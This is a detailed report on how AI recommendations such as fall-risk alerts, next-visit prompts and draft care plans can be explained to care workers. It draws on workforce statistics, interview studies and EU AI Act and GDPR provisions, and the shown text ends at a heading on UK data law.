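# Explaining AI Recommendations to Care Staff and Checking the Explanations in Use

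## Care staff and the AI systems that advise them

Care homes and home care agencies have begun to use AI systems that advise their staff on matters such as which resident may fall, whose health is changing, what to check on the next visit and which call to answer first. These staff spend their shifts washing, dressing, feeding and moving people, or organising that work. Most have no clinical degree or background in statistics. Their employers still expect them to judge the advice before acting on it, and an explanation is supposed to help them do that.

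A recommendation here is any system output that proposes an action or ranks people by need, such as an alert, a risk score or a draft care plan. An explanation is information, given with a recommendation, about why the system produced it or how far to rely on it. The operator is the care organisation that uses the system, and the supplier is the company that builds or sells it.

Legal texts use other names, and "provider" is a confusing one. The EU's AI Act uses it for the company that develops the system and calls the care organisation the "deployer", but in UK care law the "provider" is the care organisation. A rule that "the provider must monitor the system" therefore applies to the software company if it is in the AI Act, and to the care home if it was issued by an English care regulator.

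### Who care staff are

Adult social care in England had 1.59 million filled posts in 2025/26, according to figures from the workforce body Skills for Care cited in The Care Workers' Charity's *Progress on Paper, Fragile Foundations* (2026). Care workers and support workers held about 925,000 of the sector's posts in 2024/25, according to The King's Fund's *Social care 360*. Their median pay in the independent sector was £12.00 an hour in March 2025, and several years of experience added an average of 7p an hour. The United States has more than 3.2 million paid home care workers, according to the National Council on Aging (2026).

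Many care staff will not be in the same job next year. The Care Workers' Charity reports that turnover in England was 23.6% in 2025/26, which was an improvement. At that rate, a care home with fifty staff loses about twelve a year and has to introduce roughly as many newcomers to its AI system. Home Health Care News's *Home Care Aide Turnover Hits 34% Amid Modest Pay Bumps, Smaller Bonuses* (2026) gives a higher American figure of 34.11% for home care aides, from a survey in which about half the respondents came from two regions. If an explanation makes sense only after a training day, a good part of the workforce will not understand it at any given time.

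England does not require a care worker to hold a qualification or join a professional register before starting work, so training varies a great deal. Dementia is a telling case. Skills for Care data for 2025/26 show dementia training for 38% of adult social care workers, as Dementia Community reports in *Skills for Care publish ‘The state of the adult social care sector’*. Yet 60% of the care organisations that answered an official survey in early 2025 offered dementia care. (The two figures count different things, workers in one case and organisations in the other, so nobody should subtract them.)

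In one set of statistics from the Department of Health and Social Care, 97% of responding organisations said that all or most of their staff had the skills to do their job. The department did not weight the answers to represent the sector, and staff who can do their job may still be unable to judge a risk score.

Recruitment figures are only an indirect guide to how many care staff read English as a second language. According to The King's Fund, around 185,000 people started direct care roles in England between March 2022 and March 2024 after arriving from abroad, and a further 50,000 followed in 2024/25. Recruitment from abroad fell to 30,000 in 2025/26. Many international recruits have spoken English all their lives, but the figures suggest that an operator should expect some of its staff to read alerts in a second language and should find out how many.

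National figures on the length of home care visits are hard to find, so staff's own accounts are a better guide to how much time they have. Nation.Cymru's *One in four social care workers surveyed in Wales considering leaving sector* covers a 2026 survey of 7,565 people, in which one care home worker described short-staffed days as "racing against the clock". Respondents also had trouble finding time for training. Managers made up a larger share of the sample than of the registered workforce, so the survey may understate the pressure on frontline staff.

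Nurses in the UK now train to degree level and must stay on the register of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which holds them to a professional code. Their number in English social care has risen for two years running, although the NMC (2025) also pointed to persistently high turnover. When an alert arrives, a nurse can take observations, interpret them and put a clinical question to a doctor, whereas a care worker can look at the person, ask how they feel, write down what they find and call someone. Many English care homes have no nurse on site, and a home care worker is usually alone with the client.

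### What the systems take in and what they put out

Sensors are the most familiar kind. Some respond to a single event, such as a resident getting out of bed, while others collect data over weeks to learn what is normal. The University of Birmingham's *Research sets out improved process for using AI technology in social care* describes English pilots in which home sensors collected data on kettle use, toilet flushing, getting out of bed and opening the door. Software worked out the person's usual routine and flagged significant changes, which can be a sign of worsening health. RAND lists earlier detection and fewer avoidable hospital admissions among the hopes for such sensors. The pilots fell short of expectations, which the researchers traced to decision making and implementation. Flags also need interpreting by someone who knows the client, because a kettle unused since Tuesday may mean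 an illness or a few days at a daughter's house.

Different arrangements send the AI's output to different people. Signature HealthCARE, an American nursing home operator, has an AI system that detects residents' movements and notifies remote "virtual sitters", people in Louisville who each watch eight to ten residents, some of them in another state. An executive told Skilled Nursing News that the sitter phones the nurse and says that a particular resident is trying to get out of bed. The nurse therefore hears the reason for the call and can ask the sitter questions, unlike a worker who only gets a buzz on a handset. Signature reports 80% fewer falls in the buildings with the technology, but the figure comes from a conference panel, with no accompanying independent evaluation.

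Deterioration scores and fall-risk scores predict events further ahead. Trilogy Health Services, another American operator, has about 300 high-risk residents wearing a monitor on the chest. If a resident's temperature rises two degrees above their own baseline and stays there for about an hour, the nurse gets an alert, assesses the resident and calls the practitioner. Trilogy credits the device with a 60% cut in hospitalisations, which is again the company's own figure. The rule that triggers this alert is short enough to print on the screen, and it is nearly all the explanation the nurse needs. A fall-risk score is usually less transparent. It may combine past falls, medicines, mobility notes and sensor data into a number or a band such as "high" for the coming week. Managers may be able to compare scores across a whole home, while a care worker may see only a single word beside a resident's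 name.

In home care, some systems suggest what to do during a visit. The clearest public example is Dynamic Tasks, a tool from the English company Cera that is described in an undated NHS England case study. It uses the report from the previous visit and the client's recent health and care history to produce a list of next actions, which the care worker sees in an app during the visit. The tasks range from checking that the client has taken their medication or examining a bandage to contacting the client's GP about a specific concern. At the time of the case study, Cera made about 10,000 visits a day across 50 local authorities, but that figure may be well out of date.

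Cera set out to solve a real problem. Several workers may visit the same client, each alone, and the client may be unable to say what happened the day before. A prompt drawn from the previous day's report passes that knowledge to the next worker. But NHS England also presents the tool as a way for clients and the company to hold care workers to higher levels of accountability, so a worker who skips a suggested task for a good reason may have to defend the decision later. She can do that much more easily if she knows why the app suggested the task. The case study describes what the app proposes but does not mention whether it gives the worker a reason.

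Published accounts of AI that ranks calls in social care are scarce. In outline, such a system would take in alarm-button presses, sensor triggers and what the operator already knows about each caller, and produce an ordered queue for a call handler or coordinator. Unlike an alert, a queue ranks people against each other, so moving one person up moves another down. A handler checking the order therefore needs an explanation of why Mr A comes before Mrs B, which facts about Mr A alone cannot provide.

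The newest of these systems draft care plans, which set out what support a person needs and how staff should give it. They use language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned across large amounts of writing, to turn assessment notes and daily records into a draft for a manager or senior worker to edit. There is little evidence of how many operators use them. The supplier Unique IQ advertises AI to "co-author care plans" on the page that carries its *Care Technology Adoption in Adult Social Care* (2026), but this shows only that such a product is on sale. The manager knows that the text began as a machine's draft, but a care worker who opens the finished plan a month later may not. A fluent sentence with no basis in the notes looks the same as one that a colleague wrote after a long talk with the family.

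### How many operators use them

The best official numbers for England come from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey*, published in March 2026. Managers and other responsible people at 1,085 care organisations replied in February and March 2025. Monitoring equipment with sensors was the most common care technology, at 43%, followed by personal alarms at 35%. Of the organisations surveyed, 27% used no care technology.

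Size made a large difference:

| People supported | Use sensors | Use personal alarms | Use no care technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 18% | 40% |
| 11 to 50 | 48% | 38% | 22% |
| 51 to 200 | 50% | 40% | 28% |
| 200 or more | 57% | 64% | 11% |

The survey had no category for AI, so none of these figures measures its use. The sensor category covers any fall-prevention or acoustic monitoring equipment, from a pressure mat that rings a bell to a system that learns a resident's routine. A language model inside a digital care record would appear only as a digital care record, and software that ranks visits might appear as digital rostering, which 63% of respondents used. The 43% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of care organisations that take advice from AI.

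Participation in the survey was voluntary, and some respondents may have answered for one site and others for a whole group. The department itself warns against using the results to plan for the sector.

The survey shows that the share of registered care organisations with digital care records rose from 41% in December 2021 to 80% in July 2025. Risk scores, next-action prompts and draft plans all need digital records. Suppliers can add AI features to software that staff already use every day, without installing new equipment, so staff may get their first AI recommendation through a software update.

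The survey also asked about barriers over the next five years. Staff training costs and high turnover were chosen by 52% of respondents, and a lack of digital skills among staff by 39%. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, reports in *Flux and fracture* that home care is fragmenting as more small organisations enter, while care homes are consolidating into larger units. A large chain can pay someone to examine a supplier's claims and write its own rules for AI, but an agency with ten clients may struggle to do either because its manager probably also covers shifts.

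American evidence on adoption is less precise. The National Council on Aging finds that some home care organisations use sensors, fall detection and predictive analytics, and others use AI for hiring, training or claims. They report risks including false alarms, missed events and generic outputs that waste staff time. Trilogy's chief nursing officer told Skilled Nursing News that "nurses just walk away" if a tool fails at the outset.

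### One alert and four questions

An invented example will help keep the later arguments concrete. A care worker begins a night shift in a care home that has no nurse on duty. She and one colleague look after the whole floor, and a senior is on call by phone. The tablet at the desk shows the alert "high fall risk this week" beside one resident's name. The alert is based on a number from a statistical model, but she cannot see that number.

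She may want to know what to do. She could look in on the resident more often, leave a light on, move the walking frame within reach or ring the senior. More checks on one resident mean fewer for the others, and she has no authority to take some steps, such as changing a medicine. She is deciding about one night, but the alert covers a week, so she can't tell from it whether tonight is worse than yesterday.

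A care worker may also ask why the alert is about this resident. Perhaps the resident fell on Sunday, or has been getting up more often to use the toilet. The care worker can check a reason like that against what she knows. If the extra movements in the sensor data came from a grandson who stayed late three evenings in a row, she can tell that the alert rests partly on a mistake. She can't offer that correction if nobody gives her the reason, though the reason alone doesn't tell her what to do.

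A third question is how sure the system is, which a care worker needs to be told as a frequency. Suppose residents fall in 15 of every 100 weeks when they are labelled "high" risk, and in 2 of every 100 weeks when they are not. Most alerts would not be followed by a fall, but residents would still be more than seven times as likely to fall in a week when they had the label. A worker who has been told only that the risk is "high" may expect a fall, see none for a month and stop looking at the tablet.

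Last, she may wonder how the system works in general, including what data it uses, how often it updates, whether anyone has tested it on residents like hers, and what it leaves out. A good answer would help her interpret every later alert, but she has no time for it at the start of a shift. She should get it during her induction or in a conversation with the manager who decided to buy the system, who should have asked the same questions.

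## What an explanation has to tell a care worker

The care worker on the night shift wanted to know what to do, why the alert concerned this resident, how sure the system was and how it worked in general. Engineers who study "explainable AI" have mostly concentrated on the last of these questions. *What should AI explain to you?* (van Leersum, 2026) recounts that the field grew out of worries about "black box" systems, whose inner workings users cannot see, and that many of its researchers develop mathematical methods for looking inside them.

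Explainable AI has no settled definition. Van Leersum adopts a broad one from earlier work, which covers any information a system gives a user about what it does, how and why, so nearly any alert with a sentence attached would count. *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, a proposal from children's medicine, defines explainability more narrowly, as the extent to which a system can give reasons that people understand, so that they can question its output and trust it to the right degree.

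A definition for care staff also has to account for the worker's circumstances, because someone with two minutes can't use an explanation that takes ten to read. A recommendation is explainable to a care worker if she can find out, in the time she has and in words she understands, what she should do, which facts about the person in her care the advice is based on, and how often such advice is wrong. She should then be able to act on the recommendation or say why she won't.

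Transparency is a weaker requirement than explanation because it only requires information about the system to be available. A supplier can meet it by publishing a forty-page technical document, even if the care home's only copy is on the manager's laptop.

A model is interpretable if a person can read it directly and follow it from input to output. Trilogy's temperature alert, which is triggered by a rise of two degrees for about an hour, is interpretable. So is a score that adds up eleven weighted items, because anyone can do the sum by hand. But a worker who sees that score at night may still not know whether to check on the resident. A model does not have to be interpretable for its advice to be explainable, because suppliers can attach explanations to models that nobody could read directly.

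### How suppliers, managers and care professionals understood explainability

Van Leersum and Peine's Dutch study, *Only practical knowledge or knowing the algorithm?* (2025), is the closest to this subject. The researchers interviewed 21 professionals about AI in long-term care for older people, at home and in residential settings. The participants worked for technology companies, managed care or provided it. The interviews were built around scenarios and left "explainable AI" undefined so that each group could say what it meant to them. Their answers ranged from knowing the algorithm to knowing how to use the AI.

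*Ageing with AI imaginaries of explainable artificial intelligence*, a conference summary from the same research project, reports what each group wanted. Company staff thought that whoever makes a decision needs to understand how the AI system reached its own decision. They wanted explanations to stay close to the decision-maker's world and focus mainly on the data behind the output, without dwelling on technicalities or the algorithm.

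Managers put more weight on experience. They expected staff to accept AI after seeing it work in practice, and they wanted practical explanations, enough for staff to know when to trust the system and how to use it. This is reasonable for someone who has to run a rota, but staff learn from experience only if they find out how the advice turned out. A worker who checks on a resident all night after a fall alert and sees no fall can't tell whether the alert was wrong or her checks prevented one.

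Care professionals wanted explanations so they could fit care to the individual and discuss it with clients. If a daughter asks why staff have started checking on her mother at two in the morning, the worker needs a reason she can repeat in her own words to give a better answer than "the system flagged her."

Because skills and knowledge differ so much among staff, the care professionals also wanted explanations in layers: one practical, one about the data and, for those who want it, one about the algorithm. A new starter could read only the practical layer, while a colleague with more interest or more time could read further. Somewhat surprisingly, the company staff, who were closest to the technology, thought the algorithm was best left out, while the care professionals wanted the option of reading about it.

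OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's web summary of the article, divides the layered model into six parts: what the action or decision is, how to use it, which data sources the system draws on, how it uses them, a numerical representation, and the algorithm. Two parts fit into each of the researchers' three levels. But the page is unreliable. It includes "algorithm understanding" in the company staff's main focus, which fits poorly with the researchers' own account, and it displays three headline benefits with a value of zero. The six parts are therefore best treated as a convenient way to fill in the researchers' three levels.

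OwnYourAI also describes a case from the study in which a care organisation bought smart glasses to measure how much clients drank. Staff did not know which clients the glasses were for, how to use them or how to read the data, and the organisation soon stopped using them. If the account is accurate, describing the algorithm would not have helped, because staff lacked the practical level of explanation.

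The 21 interviews covered three settings, an average of seven per setting, so the contrasts between the groups are suggestive at best. *AI Explainability in Long-Term Care* (Gallistl, 2024) gives them some support. It drew on 30 interviews and 50 hours of observation around fall detection and social robots, and found that developers, care staff and older people had different and sometimes conflicting ideas of explainability. Their needs went beyond technical ones to include trust and making sense of the system in daily life.

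Hospital researchers have instead proposed dealing with such differences by writing a separate explanation for each job. *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations*, a literature review, suggests that a charge nurse, who runs a ward's shift, may need to know what is driving the current queue, how uncertain the system is, what to do now and when to call for help. A nurse manager may need to see how fairly the system spreads work across teams. But a job title is only a rough guide to what someone can follow. Van Leersum argues that needs differ even among people in the same setting. One care worker may have twenty years of experience and another on the same corridor only two weeks. A layered explanation lets each of them decide how far to read.

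### What nurses and careworkers asked for

In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024) focused on risk. Between May 2022 and February 2023 they interviewed 24 people in Dutch long-term care: 13 nurses, six care coordinators, three data specialists and two "care centralists", who answer alarms and send someone out when needed. Interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Sixteen of the 24 had a formal role in introducing digital technology at their organisation, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most colleagues. None of the four groups consisted of care workers without nursing training.

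The researchers showed the participants two imaginary dashboards. One brought together a client's sensor data and coloured it red, orange or green. The other also predicted events such as a fall and recommended what to do, for example encouraging a client to move more after an inactive spell. The participants then discussed the benefits, the dangers and what would have to be in place to use them.

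One nurse described an autistic man who often retreats to his room to avoid being overstimulated and is content there. The nurse could imagine a system reporting that he rarely leaves his room and is at risk of loneliness, and a colleague agreeing. The data level therefore matters even to care workers who have no interest in data. A worker who reads only "risk of loneliness" may press him to join activities such as bingo. If the screen also shows that the warning is based on the hours he spends in his room, anyone who knows him can see the mistake.

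Another nurse wondered how far care professionals would still have the right to say "I see it differently". A worker with a good reason to disagree may keep it to herself if she expects trouble for speaking up. An explanation can give her reasons to disagree, but only her employer can make it safe for her to voice them.

From these discussions Lukkien and colleagues drew seven prerequisites for responsible use:

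1. Staff, clients and others regularly discuss which data the system should collect. Most participants wanted only essential data, tied to a goal that client and caregiver have agreed.
2. The system is proactive but leaves the decision to people. It points to a concern, and caregivers largely work out the response themselves.
3. Developers add advanced functions in small steps, as trust and experience grow. One data specialist wanted a quality mark, and no use of systems without it.
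4. Developers and operators adapt the system to each group of users, including clients.
5. They take measures against bias and narrow perspectives.
6. People remain at the centre of the process by which the system and its users learn.
7. Using the system becomes routine.

Several of the seven prerequisites depend on explanation, although it is not listed as one itself. Clients cannot discuss what data to collect unless somebody tells them what the system does with it. The second prerequisite is also in tension with a simple reading of the layered model. If the top layer is an instruction, staff may stop thinking about the person in front of them, which many participants feared would result from heavy reliance on such systems. "More movement at night than usual, please find out why" leaves more room for judgement than "check hourly", though a new agency worker alone on a corridor may well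 prefer the instruction.

Frontline careworkers from England, Wales and Scotland gave their own views at a roundtable at Reuben College, Oxford, in May 2024. The Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* records what they agreed. They were thinking mainly of generative AI such as ChatGPT, which produces text, so their statement applies better to draft care plans than to risk scores.

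The careworkers said they often go a full day without a break and often get no pay for time spent training, and that their employers often disregard their professional opinions even though careworkers know the people they support. They thought AI could help them if used correctly. They wanted developers to be open about each product's limitations, teach them to use it safely and tell them what happens to the data, without a "sales pitch". They expected employers to set out if, when and how staff may use AI, and to take full responsibility for any harm when staff have followed the procedures.

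They also wanted several levels of AI training, and a contact person in the company for staff with less training. Every member of staff should have a basic awareness of AI if the company uses it. In this arrangement, people provide the layers of explanation, and a colleague, unlike a screen, can notice when someone looks puzzled.

The care workers asked for general knowledge of the tool, written permission and protection if something goes wrong. They never asked for a reason with each output. They advised colleagues to check anything a chatbot produces before acting on it, since it may sound reliable and be made up. That is good advice, but checking takes time they had just said they didn't have. A draft care plan that showed which daily note each sentence came from would make the check much quicker.

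### What hospital clinicians said about explained alerts

Alerts that give reasons have been studied more closely in hospitals. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed these clinicians a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early warning score. The prototype displayed each prediction with the three factors that had contributed most to it, according to two different explanation methods.

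The two methods did not always agree. For one patient, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the three factors from the other method matched it. This mostly did not worry the clinicians, who cared more about whether the prediction was right. Nearly all of them said that an alert should prompt someone to review the patient, taking into account everything else known about them.

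Their calm is less reassuring for a care home. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was correct, but staff facing a live alert cannot know whether it is. An intensive care nurse can also check an odd explanation against monitors and blood results. A care worker has much less to check it against, so a wrong explanation could more easily lead her to act on the wrong problem.

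A senior nurse in an adult unit said that juniors are still learning and "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Rahman and colleagues suggest that junior clinicians are still developing their clinical reasoning and may learn from the output, while senior ones use it to confirm what they already think and look at the explanation mainly when the output surprises them. Only two of the 14 participants said experience affects the need for explanation, and only three were juniors, which in this study meant having under ten years' experience. Six pointed instead to the complexity of the patient's condition and of the decision.

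The argument about juniors applies only partly to care staff. A care worker usually lacks the degree-level physiology that helps a junior nurse understand an explanation, however long she has been in the job. But a care worker with fifteen years' experience may know a resident's habits better than any clinician. She needs help with the medical meaning of a reason and hardly any with judging whether it fits the resident, while a new care worker needs help with both.

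*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of earlier studies, describes the opposite worry about inexperience. One hospital participant feared that novices would follow an on-screen recommendation without asking whether it suited the case. Both worries can be right, since the person with the most to learn from an explanation may also be the least inclined to question it.

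Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted explanations they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than standalone routine figures. The senior nurse gave length of stay as an example of a bad explanation, because everyone already knows that patients who stay longer run more risks. The equivalent in a care home would be an alert with "aged 89" as the reason. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Six wanted to see how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased, and one of them, a doctor, asked for "shades of confidence".

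Few clinicians seem to want details of the algorithm. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works", a resident physician said in one of the studies in the scoping review. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and their colleagues tried three types of explanation for an early-warning system and found none of them sufficient alone. They liked a ranking of the factors best, but would have preferred to combine it with the other two, a statement of what would have changed the result and a short rule. They also called for layers, but their layers were different techniques, whereas the Dutch layers go from the practical to the technical.

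Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as users gain confidence in its predictions. They interviewed people for an hour at most and did not follow anyone over time, so this is a hypothesis. If it holds, high staff turnover means that a care home will always have some staff who are new to the tool and for whom explanations matter most.

All these participants were describing what they needed, mostly in response to imaginary systems or a desktop prototype. A nurse who asks for a confidence figure in an interview may never look at it on a difficult night, and a fluent explanation may sway someone who says she has no use for one. Interviews are good at revealing things a designer would not have thought of, such as the contented man in his room. They can't establish whether explanations improve staff decisions, but controlled experiments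 can test that. The counts also can't be generalized to the workforce, because researchers chose the participants for their knowledge, not as a representative sample.

### The fall alert in layers

Here is the invented night-shift alert again, with each part of the layered model written out. The wording follows the six-part version.

| Level | Part | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Action | High fall risk this week. Look in more often at night and put the walking frame within reach. |
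| Practical | How to use it | This covers seven days, not tonight in particular. About 15 in 100 such warnings come before a fall. Ring the senior if the resident seems unsteady or confused. If you know the warning is mistaken, write down why. |
| Data | Sources | Falls record, movement sensor, list of medicines. The system has no information about visitors, lighting or shoes. |
| Data | How the system used them | One fall on Sunday. Far more movement in the room than usual on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday evenings. |
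| Algorithm | Numbers | Estimated chance of a fall this week: 18%. The word "high" appears from 10% upwards. Sunday's fall added most to the estimate. |
| Algorithm | The model | A statistical model that the supplier built from the records of other care homes. The figure of 15 in 100 comes from those homes. Nobody has checked it here yet. |

The care worker can read the first row in a few seconds and start. If she has another minute, the fourth row is probably the most valuable, because she can match the named evenings to the grandson's late visits. She couldn't have done that if the screen had shown "increased night-time activity" instead. The visits don't explain Sunday's fall, so she has reason to doubt part of the warning but not to ignore it. She can tell the senior this in one sentence.

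The last two rows are for other people or other times of day. The final sentence should alarm a manager deciding whether to renew the contract.

Some alerts need far fewer layers of explanation. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI in Long-Term Care* (Kampel, Gallistl and von Laufenberg) describes ceiling-mounted depth sensors that follow residents' posture and movement and send an alert when they detect a predefined fall pattern. The alert means that a resident may have just fallen, and the worker needs to go and look. It would still help her to know which harmless movements tend to set off the alert, but she can learn that in her first week, so the alert doesn't need to include it.

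The layered model does not fully settle the order of the rows. How often an alert turns out to be wrong, here 15 in 100, belongs near the top because it is practical information that matters to staff even if they don't want to know how the algorithm works. The six-part version puts numbers fifth, next to the algorithm, and if a designer followed it literally, most staff would never see this figure.

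### Two hard cases

Suppose the tablet had shown this instead: "Fall probability 0.18. Average 0.03; prior fall +0.08; nocturnal activity index +0.05; psychotropic burden +0.02." Suppose also that every figure is right, that the model did start from an average of 3% and add those amounts, and that "psychotropic burden" is a fair name for the resident's load of medicines that act on the mind. The care worker still can't use this, so under the definition for care staff the recommendation is unexplained, even though the supplier has been transparent and a data scientist would call it a decent explanation.

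In a home where the staff change from night to night, the same alert could count as explained on one shift, to a nurse who knows some statistics, and unexplained on the next. This may seem harsh on the supplier, but it means an operator should test explanations on the least prepared person who will have to act on them, including someone who reads English as a second language. The technical version is still worth keeping on a lower layer, where a manager or the supplier's engineers can find it when something goes wrong. Putting it into plain words also risks misdescribing what the model did.

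In the other case, the message on the screen looks much better: "High fall risk this week, because of a fall on Sunday and more movement than usual at night. Look in more often and put the walking frame within reach." It is short and accurate. The care worker can see what to do and compare the reasons with what she knows. The message omits only how often such warnings are wrong.

This alert would probably meet the definition of explainability in *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, which covers the reasons for an output and puts signs of uncertainty and the model's limitations under a broader transparency. That division is sensible for an engineer or a regulator, but a care worker has to decide how much of the night to spend on one resident. Giving them a reason without an error rate can do harm, because a good reason makes a warning feel more certain than it is.

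Suppose four of a home's 40 residents have the "high" label in any one week. Over ten weeks, staff see 40 warnings. At the invented rate of 15 falls per 100 labelled weeks, six of the warnings come before a fall and 34 do not. The other residents have 360 weeks without a warning between them, and at the invented rate of two falls per 100 weeks, about seven of those weeks include a fall. More than half of the falls therefore happen to people with no warning beside their names. A worker who knew this would still check on the four, but she would be less likely to skip the rest. Some of the Dutch participants had raised this danger when they spoke of a false sense of security.

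Repeating the same statistics with every alert might teach staff to skip the text. An operator could instead cover error rates at induction, but that would meet the definition only for as long as staff remembered the figures, which is a lot to expect of an agency worker on her first night. A single line that she can open with a tap is a fair compromise.

Often the supplier will not know the error rate for a particular home. The explanation should then include the sentence "nobody has measured how often this is wrong here", so that a care worker can rely a bit more on her own observations until somebody has measured it.

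## What law and official guidance require

Laws in the EU, the UK and the United States require explanations of AI systems, but mostly for people other than care workers. Suppliers must give operators general information about the system, though few will choose to state beside their alerts that nobody has measured how often the alerts are wrong in that setting. Operators must explain individual decisions to residents and clients if the consequences are serious enough. None of these laws gives a care worker the right to know why a particular alert concerns a particular resident.

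Most of what governments and regulators have written specifically for social care is advice, so an operator can ignore it without breaking the law, even where it contains the word "must". An inspector may still ask why the operator didn't follow it.

### Which care tools EU law treats as high-risk

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the main duties to explain apply only to high-risk systems, so an operator first has to find out whether a tool is high-risk. A care tool can be high-risk because it is a medical device or because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III.

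The medical device route applies only if the tool is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Whether software is a device depends on the purpose its supplier claims for it, so two products with identical mathematics can fall under different law. EU device law covers software meant to predict or prevent a disease, but its wording for injuries mentions neither. A supplier could therefore argue that a fall is an accident, so a score that predicts falls is not a medical device. That argument would be hard to sustain if the supplier's brochure also promised early warning of heart failure.

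Suppliers of the lowest-risk devices assess their own products, and those devices do not become high-risk under the AI Act. Software that informs a diagnosis or a treatment usually belongs in a higher class and needs an outside assessment.

Annex III applies whether or not a tool has a medical purpose. Three of its entries could matter in care:

- tools with which public authorities decide who gets, keeps or loses essential services, such as a council's tool for setting hours of home care
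- tools that classify emergency calls or set the priority for sending emergency services
- tools that monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks on the basis of workers' behaviour or personal traits

It is unclear whether a system that ranks alarm-button calls fits the second entry, because some calls are emergencies and others are about a dropped remote control, and the person who responds is often a home care worker. The third entry could cover an app like Cera's Dynamic Tasks if a supplier sold it in the EU and employers used it to judge their staff. NHS England's case study mentions higher accountability for care workers, which suggests that such use is plausible. The Act would then protect the worker as someone the app monitors, but the app's advice to her about the client might not count as high-risk.

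A supplier can take a listed tool out of the high-risk class by documenting that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not apply to any system that profiles people, such as one that ranks callers by need. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate such things as a person's health or behaviour.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have a later deadline. A private care home that buys a fall-risk system in 2027 could use it for years without the duties applying.

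### What suppliers and operators will owe under the AI Act

Article 13 requires the supplier (the Act's "provider") to build a high-risk system so that the operator can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also write clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. The supplier of a high-risk fall alert would therefore have to include an accuracy figure in the instructions.

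A care home may not be able to use the supplier's accuracy figure. Suppliers often express accuracy as the chance that the system gives a higher score to a person who later falls than to a person who does not. A system can reach 0.80 on this measure even if, as with the invented alert, 85 of every 100 warnings are not followed by a fall, so the figure does not mean that the system is right 80% of the time. An operator who wants to know how often a warning is followed by a fall should ask for that number specifically.

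Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it in a particular case. No other binding rule comes as close to what the care worker on the night shift wanted.

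However, Article 14 benefits the people to whom the operator assigns oversight, and an operator might assign it to a manager who works days. Article 26 limits this somewhat by requiring operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A manager who is off duty at night cannot decide to disregard an alert, so the sensible reading is that the worker holding the tablet is one of the overseers and needs the training and authority. No court has confirmed that reading, because the duties have not started.

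Operators must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the workers who will be subject to it. If an Annex III system helps to make decisions about residents or clients, the operator must tell them. These last two duties require only a notice that the system is in use, so a poster in the staff room might be enough for the workers, even though it would not help anyone judge an alert.

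Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to have the operator explain what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses in Annex III, for example when a council uses a listed tool to help decide to cut someone's hours of care. It does not cover a fall-risk score from a medical device, even though the Act also treats that device as high-risk.

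### What counts as a meaningful explanation

Data protection law already gives rights to the person whose data a system uses. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

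In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled much of what "meaningful information" means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her credit too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and the question of how much it had to tell her went to the CJEU.

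The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied to her data but need not disclose the algorithm. The judges considered neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation an adequate explanation. They suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it cannot simply refuse but must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the trade secret against her right to an explanation.

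The case was about a phone contract, but its standard suits care well. The message that began "Fall probability 0.18" would not meet it. A statement about changed data could resolve the question about the grandson's visits. In that invented example, the model adds its factors together, so without the extra evening movement the resident's estimated chance of a fall would have been 13%, still above the 10% threshold for "high". The care worker would learn that she was right about the visits but that the resident should keep the label.

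The right to an explanation belongs to the resident and applies only when a decision is solely automated and has a significant effect. A decision to check on someone more often at night is unlikely to meet either condition. The effect could be significant if a client lay on the floor for an hour because of a queue, or if a home refused someone a place because of a score.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person presses the final button. In the earlier SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the court held in 2023 that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains. That case concerned contracts, and nobody knows how far judges would extend it to care. If they did, a resident would have a stronger right to an explanation under this article in a home where staff follow every score without thinking than in one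 where staff weigh the scores. The second home would probably be better able to explain its decisions, though.

### Automated decisions under UK data law

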